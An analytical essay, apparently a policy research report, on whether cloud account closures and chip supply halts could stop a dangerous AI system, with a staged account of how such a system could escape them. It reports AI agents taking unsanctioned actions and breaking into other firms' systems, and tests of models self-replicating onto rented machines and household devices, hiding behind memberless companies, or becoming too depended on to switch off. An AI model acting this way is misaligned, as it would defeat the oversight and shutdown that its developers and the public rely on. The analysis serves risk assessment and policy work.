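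The International Criminal Court had already decided to replace Microsoft Office on its 1,800 workstations with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German state owns, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). A court official called the change costly and inconvenient in the short term. Reuters' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the court had made the switch, found workarounds for banking and health insurance, and begun paying staff months in advance.

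Two weeks later, on October 9, the United States tested these preparations by sanctioning the whole court and giving American companies six months to end their business with it, according to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026). The US Treasury exempted certain dealings in telecommunications and enterprise software, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), but it can withdraw the exemptions at any time.

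The court found it much harder to replace everything else. The Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) cites a court official's estimate that more than 90% of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies in early 2025, and describes a complete separation as nearly impossible. European suppliers also fear US sanctions. The Dutch cloud company ProcoliX turned down contracts with the court, according to *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) on the Russian trade site CNews. In November the Dutch government was still looking for a way to keep the court's international payments going, according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026) describes the court as in "survival mode".

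The case supports the erosion argument, since the loss of one email account helped persuade an institution to replace its software. But it also shows that a customer can drop one American supplier and still be exposed to many others.

### Sovereign clouds

The dispute added to European interest in "sovereign clouds", services meant to keep a foreign government from reading a customer's data or shutting off the service. The Dutch government is building its own digital work environment for civil servants, with a first release due at the end of 2027 (Haslam, 2026, *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft and toward alternative NixOS-based software*). Eight municipalities are already testing it (Rudra, 2026, *The Netherlands Built a Nix-Basd Linux Desktop*).

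In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services. The research firm Gartner forecast in early 2026 that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from about $7 billion in 2025 to nearly $13 billion in 2026. That is a small amount next to the $168 billion that businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Many customers worry about American providers but keep using them. Synergy Research Group found in 2025 that European providers' share of their home market had stayed at about 15% since 2022.

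American companies have responded by selling cloud services that give customers more independence. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft would defend government customers in US courts, and that its Azure Local service can run some workloads while temporarily disconnected. These protections against political interference could also weaken an emergency shutoff. Microsoft couldn't remotely stop a dangerous AI system running on disconnected equipment, and a lawsuit could delay a government shutoff order.

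If customers moved to European providers, the US government would have less control and a joint shutoff would be harder, though the providers could still cut off an AI system. Customers would weaken the cloud lever more by moving to their own machines.

### China's chips

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted sales. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. The dispute is over whether US controls sped up or slowed down the industry's development.

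Those who think the controls backfired argue that they increased demand for Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips and TSMC's factories. Once those companies could no longer count on either, Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC gained customers who had few other choices. In 2024 the Chinese government raised another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip fund, roughly as much as in the first two rounds together. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia did lose sales there, though Huang had a financial interest in looser controls.

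The other reading rests on how few good chips China makes. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each does roughly 80% as much arithmetic as an H100, so the plan came to about 480,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 13 million added worldwide in 2025. Huawei also announced that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would perform about 10^15 8-bit operations a second, which is half the H100's speed and slower than the 910C.

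SMIC has no EUV machines, so it must make advanced processors with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. Memory also limits production. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, could produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. Huawei had relied on stockpiled foreign memory and on processors that TSMC had made for another customer.

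Both readings can be right because they concern different controls. Restrictions on finished chips gave Chinese manufacturers a protected market, while restrictions on equipment and memory limited how many chips they could make.

China's own government now adds to that protection. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly took offence and discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. In November Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Beijing later held up hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s in Hong Kong. Relaxing a restriction may therefore do little to restore dependence once a government has decided that dependence is dangerous.

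Fishman warns that the American aim of deterring China with the threat of a cutoff conflicts with the aim of holding back its abilities. Deterrence would require China to keep depending on American chips, while holding it back would mean cutting off the chips now. A plan to halt chip supplies in an AI emergency is closer to deterrence, because it needs as much of the world as possible to depend on factories that would take part in the halt.

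### When control counts against a supplier

Governments may also distrust a supplier in their own country. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

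Developers stop a misbehaving model with much the same power that the court accepted as a risk. The ruling doesn't forbid them to keep that power, but a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to offer a version that it can't change or withdraw after delivery. The military would then have to stop that version itself if it misbehaved.

Customers also have some reason to worry about a company's own decisions. When Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli defence ministry unit, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

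### Bystanders and false alarms

Shutting down a shared cloud would harm far more people than closing one account. Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR estimated in 2018 that a three-to-six-day outage at one of the largest cloud providers would cost American businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion. Spending on cloud services has since grown several-fold, so the loss would probably be much larger now.

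A general halt in chip supplies is even less selective. OpenAI used between 11% and 15% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If new chips went to users in the same proportions, a halt aimed at a developer of that size would deny other users about six to eight chips for each one it denied the target. The group of 10,000 agents in the earlier example needs only 1,600 chips, so a year's halt at the 2025 rate of deliveries would deny other users about 8,000 chips for each one the group needed.

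Retaliation, as in the Nexperia dispute, could add to the harm. Farrell argues in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States must now defend itself against powers with chokepoints of their own. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Fishman cites an estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of one of them, neodymium, would cut US output by more than $600 billion.

False alarms would make people less willing to accept such harm again. If stopping a real incident prevents $10 billion of damage, a measure is worth its cost, on average, only when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds that cost divided by $10 billion. The costs in the table are illustrative, except for the last, which is roughly one month of Nvidia's revenue.

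| Measure | Cost | Worth taking if the chance of a real incident is above |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one project | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Suspend a large developer for a day | $50 million | 1 in 200 |
| Shut down a cloud region for a day | $500 million | 1 in 20 |
| Stop all sales of AI chips for a month | $17 billion | Never, for harm of this size |

Suppose officials have seen ten alarms, one of them real, and so estimate a one in ten chance that the next is real. At those odds, shutting down the region is worthwhile. After ten more false alarms, the estimate falls to one in 20, and a shutdown only breaks even. After one more false alarm, it would no longer be worthwhile, even though the next alarm might be real. Suspending a single project would remain worthwhile after thousands of false alarms, and would give fewer innocent customers a reason to leave.

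A catastrophe would cost much more than $10 billion and could justify every measure in the table, but officials would have to believe the warning. Fewer officials would believe it if earlier shutdowns had been mistakes or had served a political purpose.

### Keeping the levers for emergencies

Governments might weaken the incentive to build alternatives by keeping these powers for narrow emergencies that they have defined together in advance. The history of SWIFT gives this some support. When Europe and the United States acted together against Iran in 2012, Europe had no reason to build an alternative. It began to look for one only after the United States acted against its wishes.

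Fishman draws a similar lesson from the Group of Seven's freeze of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Over the next three years, the dollar's share of international payments rose while the euro, pound and yen lost share. Because all the main Western issuers had joined the freeze, moving from one of their currencies to another offered little protection.

A state can also preserve its influence by using such levers sparingly. Farrell and Newman write that the United States mostly avoided pressing its internet companies for political favours, partly because it wanted to persuade other countries not to control the internet themselves.

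An agreement on AI emergencies could use the safeguards suggested earlier for joint shutoffs, such as independent confirmation and a time limit. It could also require compensation for innocent customers, which would give them less reason to leave after a mistaken shutoff. China might accept the agreement more readily if it had a say in shutoff decisions.

A promise to use these powers only in AI emergencies is hard to make believable. Fishman notes that American officials of both parties have warned against overusing sanctions since 2016, yet every president this century has imposed them at about twice the rate of the one before. A customer cannot easily tell whether a government will keep to that limit, especially if the same government uses similar powers against a court.

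Keeping a lever in reserve also leaves it untested. Providers could practise cutting off volunteers' accounts and publish the results, which would reveal faults without affecting anyone who had not agreed. But even if providers never used the lever for real, some customers would buy their own hardware to save money and stop depending on them.

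## At what stage does an AI system's computing power escape both levers?

An AI system escapes account closures once it runs on hardware that no cloud provider owns. It would also have to make its own chips and repair its own machines to escape a halt in chip supplies completely, which no AI system can do today. But either lever could become useless much earlier if nobody can find the system's machines or nobody is willing to switch them off.

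### Six stages

The table orders the possibilities by who could still take the hardware away.

| Stage | Who can still withdraw the hardware | Closing cloud accounts | Halting supplies | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer's service on rented machines | The developer or its cloud provider | Stops it within hours | Limits its growth | Nothing, since this is normal today |
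| 2. Unauthorised running inside the developer's systems | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents | Stops it along with the developer's other work, but only on rented machines | Almost no effect | Agents with wide access and weak monitoring |
| 3. Copies on machines rented elsewhere | Each provider that finds a copy | Stops the copies that somebody finds | Raises the rent | Weights outside the developer's control, money, and a provider that accepts the customer |
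| 4. Hardware owned by a company or person acting for the system | The owner, the courts and the police | No effect | Stops purchases and repairs, while existing chips last for years | Enough money to buy servers, and somebody to hold them |
| 5. Data centres that a state protects or people can't do without | The government, if it is willing | Possible in law, unlikely in practice | Limits growth if other countries control the supplies | Government backing or deep dependence |
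| 6. AI-run production of chips and robots | Nobody, except by force | No effect | No effect | Automated mines, power plants, chip factories and repairs |

A system does not have to go through these stages in order. A chatbot could become indispensable without any copy leaving its developer's data centres.

A system could also be in two stages at once. Suppose the group of 10,000 agents in the earlier example rents 80 of its 200 servers and owns the other 120 through a company. Closing its accounts would leave it with 6,000 agents. If suppliers also refused it chips and parts, and 9% of its chips failed each year, it would have about 4,500 agents after three years.

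### While people still hold the machines

On July 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run one challenge 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

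AISI could act quickly because it was running the test and did not need anyone else's agreement to stop it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, OpenAI took four days to work out that they were its own. At this stage, an operator can easily stop an agent once it knows what the agent is doing, so most of the delay comes from finding out.

METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, after considering means, motive and opportunity separately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. However, any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so the published findings may make the industry look better than it is. METR planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

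### Copies on other people's machines

AISI's *RepliBench* tests divide self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. In the first results, from 2025, five leading models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of simple security setups. They struggled with identity checks and with keeping a deployment running.

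On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, AISI found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the models did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at installing copies and keeping access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove they could.

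*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these steps together. Agents had to break into vulnerable machines on a test network and start a working model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and its later Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and its later GPT-5.4 in 33%.

These commercial models were copying the weights of Qwen, an open Chinese model, not their own. An agent built on Claude would need to steal Claude's weights to copy itself this way. Qwen's weights are public, and a small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of attempts using a single ageing A100 chip.

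In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, although some were improving. The later results cast doubt on that judgement for copying between poorly protected machines, but they are much weaker evidence that a copy could survive for months while people searched for it.

A copy of an AI system might not need a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small models on cheap household electronics for Anthropic. They ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton,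 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a model could spread through a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, was the only open model they tried that completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. One small model, with nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

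Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. A replicator that ran on household devices would have no central point that anyone could shut off.

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software had started the agents and told them to spread, and the target machines did not require a login. This is a fair criticism of the success rate, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. According to Saxton, they also acknowledge that they do not yet have a complete replicator. Some household devices on the real internet are better protected than others, so the test is weak evidence of how many a replicator could reach.

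Even a successful replicator would have very little computing power. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every four days, 15 infected TV boxes would become a million in a little over two months. If each copy ran on 15 boxes, the million boxes would together generate about 26,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimates for short requests imply that five Nvidia GB200 or GB300 chips could generate as many while running a model nearly 40 times as large.

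But the copies could be very hard to remove. The owner of a TV box has little reason to inspect it, and the Conficker worm stayed on millions of computers despite the campaign against it. Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* According to Zhou and Freeman, the new part is that an AI worm could work out by itself how to use unfamiliar devices.

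Closing cloud accounts or halting chip supplies would not stop copies of an AI system on household devices, because the devices are not rented and are already in people's homes. Manufacturers could fix the devices' security weaknesses, and internet providers could disconnect infected customers, but someone would have to persuade thousands of companies and millions of owners to cooperate.

### Companies that software directs

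An AI system can't own a server in its own name, because no country's law treats software as a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising it as one. But a company can own servers, and its directors can do whatever an AI system advises. This requires no unusual law and is probably the easiest way for a system to get its own hardware, but it depends on people, any of whom could sell the servers or go to the police.

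Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law does not require people to stay involved. He first proposed the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company (LLC) is a common type of American business whose owners, called members, are not normally responsible for its debts. Its operating agreement is a contract that sets out how the company makes decisions.

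*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) gives a version of the argument in four steps. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the company adopt an operating agreement under which a piece of software decides what the company does. Next, the founder transfers the software and any machines to the company. Finally, the founder resigns, leaving the company with no members. The software still isn't a legal person, but the company is, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue.

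The dispute is mostly about what happens after the founder resigns. A model LLC law that many states have used dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replied on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. New York's law allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.

Matthew Scherer, the most persistent critic of this reading, thinks courts would refuse to let such a company continue because that would violate the intent of the LLC laws. Bayern answers that two LLCs could own each other, so each would have a member. He adds that one willing state would be enough, since the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs. In the Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he said that regulators would find such companies very hard to prevent.

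Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts the legal argument and finds it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argues that software can use a company's identity to trade and accumulate wealth, and that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. The laws in Idaho and Utah may do little to prevent this, because Bayern's scheme requires a state to recognise only the company.

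These companies would still have to obey the law. Bayern accepts that regulators could act against one and that a state could seek to dissolve it. A company that ignored a lawsuit could lose by default, so the software would need to be able to hire a lawyer. Police could seize the servers under a court order if investigators knew where they were. The practical difficulty is again finding out that an AI system controls the company. An LLC with a cooperative human member might attract less attention than one with no human members.

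Unreliable agents have been another obstacle. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* suggests that this may not last, citing METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months. It also describes organisations that combine AI with blockchain records as an early form of self-running business.

A system with a good income can afford to buy hardware. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 1,600 chips for 10,000 agents would cost about $50 million, less than two years' rent. The eight chips for a single server would cost about $250,000. If the 50 agents on that server earned $1,000 a day after electricity and other costs, they could pay for a second set of chips in 250 days.

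A supply halt would slow this growth even if it did not affect the first server. If the halt made chips four times as expensive, the agents would have to save for 1,000 days. Renewable chip licences would give a regulator another way to stop a system that owned its servers.

### When nobody will switch it off

A provider may have the right to close an account and still not do so, for the commercial reasons given in earlier sections. A government might also protect the data centre, or so many people might depend on the system that a shutdown would do more harm than most officials would accept.

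Governments already protect data centres. In September 2024 the UK classed them as critical national infrastructure, like energy and water supplies, so that the government would help them prepare for and recover from attacks and outages. If a government came to rely on an AI system for its defence, it might go further and forbid the provider to cut that system off.

Other countries could still refuse to sell chips to such a government, unless it had its own chip factories. They could also use sabotage or a military attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses both as threats states might use to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects.

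Dependence also makes a false alarm more expensive. In the earlier example, where a real incident would do $10 billion of damage, a 1 in 200 chance was enough to justify suspending a large developer for a day. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the developer's models, a day's suspension might cost $5 billion, and the chance would need to be at least 1 in 2.

Some people would defend an AI system because they are attached to it. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so daily. It also found that negative posts in an online community for users of a companion app rose sharply during outages, and that some users described symptoms of withdrawal.

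OpenAI met this kind of resistance in August 2025, when it removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Users complained so strongly that the company restored the model to paying customers within days. The complaints delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how dependence could go much further without an AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems increasingly took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to listen to people. Each replacement might make sense to whoever ordered it, and people could lose their influence without hostile AI or any single dramatic advance.

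Dependence on an AI system would affect the two levers in much the same way as its escape. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system run its control room, and after ten years no longer employs anyone who can do the work by hand. The company still owns the servers and can switch them off, but its customers might lose power if it did. A rival that kept its operators would have higher costs, so competition would push both companies towards this dependence.

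*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, people hand over control step by step. Researchers find signs that a company's leading AI system is working against the company, but a committee of company and government officials keeps using it, mainly because they fear losing a race with China. The system's successors advise the government and direct a fast-growing robot industry, and they kill almost everyone once they no longer need people.

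The AI systems in that story have no reason to flee to rented servers, because people keep giving them better data centres. The story is fiction, so it illustrates how the steps could fit together but gives little evidence of how likely they are.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is a substantial assumption, because people losing their jobs or influence might strike, vote for restrictions or block new data centres, and any of these could slow AI development before a shutdown became unthinkable.

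Institutions can also limit their dependence. Many hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail. An electricity company could keep enough trained operators to run the grid by hand for a few weeks, and regulators could require every company to do so, so that none lost business by paying for the operators.

### Scattered copies or indispensable systems?

The main disagreement is over when control is lost. One view is that it happens once copies of a capable model are running in places nobody knows about, because nobody can then find them or switch them off. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) lends this some support, having found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying, partly with money from crime, until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

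The other view is that scattered copies would stay weak, and a system becomes unstoppable only when people depend on it or defend it. Hardware figures mostly support this view for now. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a thousand times as many H100-equivalents as the group of 10,000 agents would need. A developer could use some of those chips to search for the copies and fix the weaknesses they exploited.

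Scattered copies matter more if serious harm requires little computing power. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous on a single server, and shutting it down afterwards would not undo the harm. A single copy is also easy to move to another server because there are small providers that could host it. Defenders would have to keep looking as long as any copy survived.

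Researchers could settle part of this dispute by measuring how much hardware a dangerous task takes and whether agents can earn more than they cost to run. If agents on a $250,000 set of chips cleared only $60 a day, they would have about enough to replace the 9% of chips that failed each year, but at $1,000 a day they could expand.

Those who worry about scattered copies want developers to guard their models' weights and cloud providers to check their customers, while those who worry about dependence want governments and companies to be able to work without any particular AI system. Scattered copies could also lead to dependence, for example if rogue copies set up a useful business and customers came to rely on it without knowing that an AI ran it.

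If an AI system needs a large data centre, people's dependence on it looks like a greater threat to both levers than concealment. Hiding hundreds of thousands of chips is very difficult, but a popular service can run that many openly. Knowing which account to close is little help once closing it would shut down hospitals or cut off the electricity supply.

### Factories that run without people

Even an indispensable system depends on people who mine metals, make chips and repair machines. Ajeya Cotra of METR uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that control enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to need no mental or physical work from people. Cotra argues in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that such AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

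Part of their debate is about tacit knowledge, which workers have but have never written down. Chipmaking requires a great deal of it. In 2023 TSMC had the machines and written instructions for its first factory in Arizona, but it postponed production because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan.

An EUV lithography machine also has about 100,000 parts, so AI-run factories that could make 99% of them would still need people to supply the other 1,000. If a system only had to keep itself running, it could use older kinds of chips, which factories can make without EUV, but it would need more chips and more electricity to do the same work.

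The research group Forethought expects people to do most of the physical work at first. In *The industrial explosion*, it estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Making the workers more productive would roughly double output, running organisations better would triple it, and moving more people into manual jobs would double it again.

People could still stop production in that phase by refusing to work, although they would give up a large increase in their standard of living. They would lose that power as robots replaced them. How quickly that happened would depend on how fast robots could build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in about 60 years, but if it doubled every year it would take ten.

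A system that had lost its suppliers would have to replace its hardware before too much of it wore out. If 9% of its chips failed each year, it would have 39% left after ten years. It would have to build a chip industry in that time, with shrinking computing power and probably with governments trying to prevent it.

A system that people willingly supplied would have no such deadline. Mining companies, chipmakers and robot makers could each automate their own work to save money, and together they could create an industry that no longer needed people, even if nobody had planned it. That seems a more plausible route to self-sufficiency than building everything in secret.

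Governments could try to keep human workers doing one essential step, such as servicing lithography machines or making their mirrors, so that people would still have something to withhold from an otherwise automated industry. Production would be slower and more expensive, and every country with a chip industry would have to resist automating that step.
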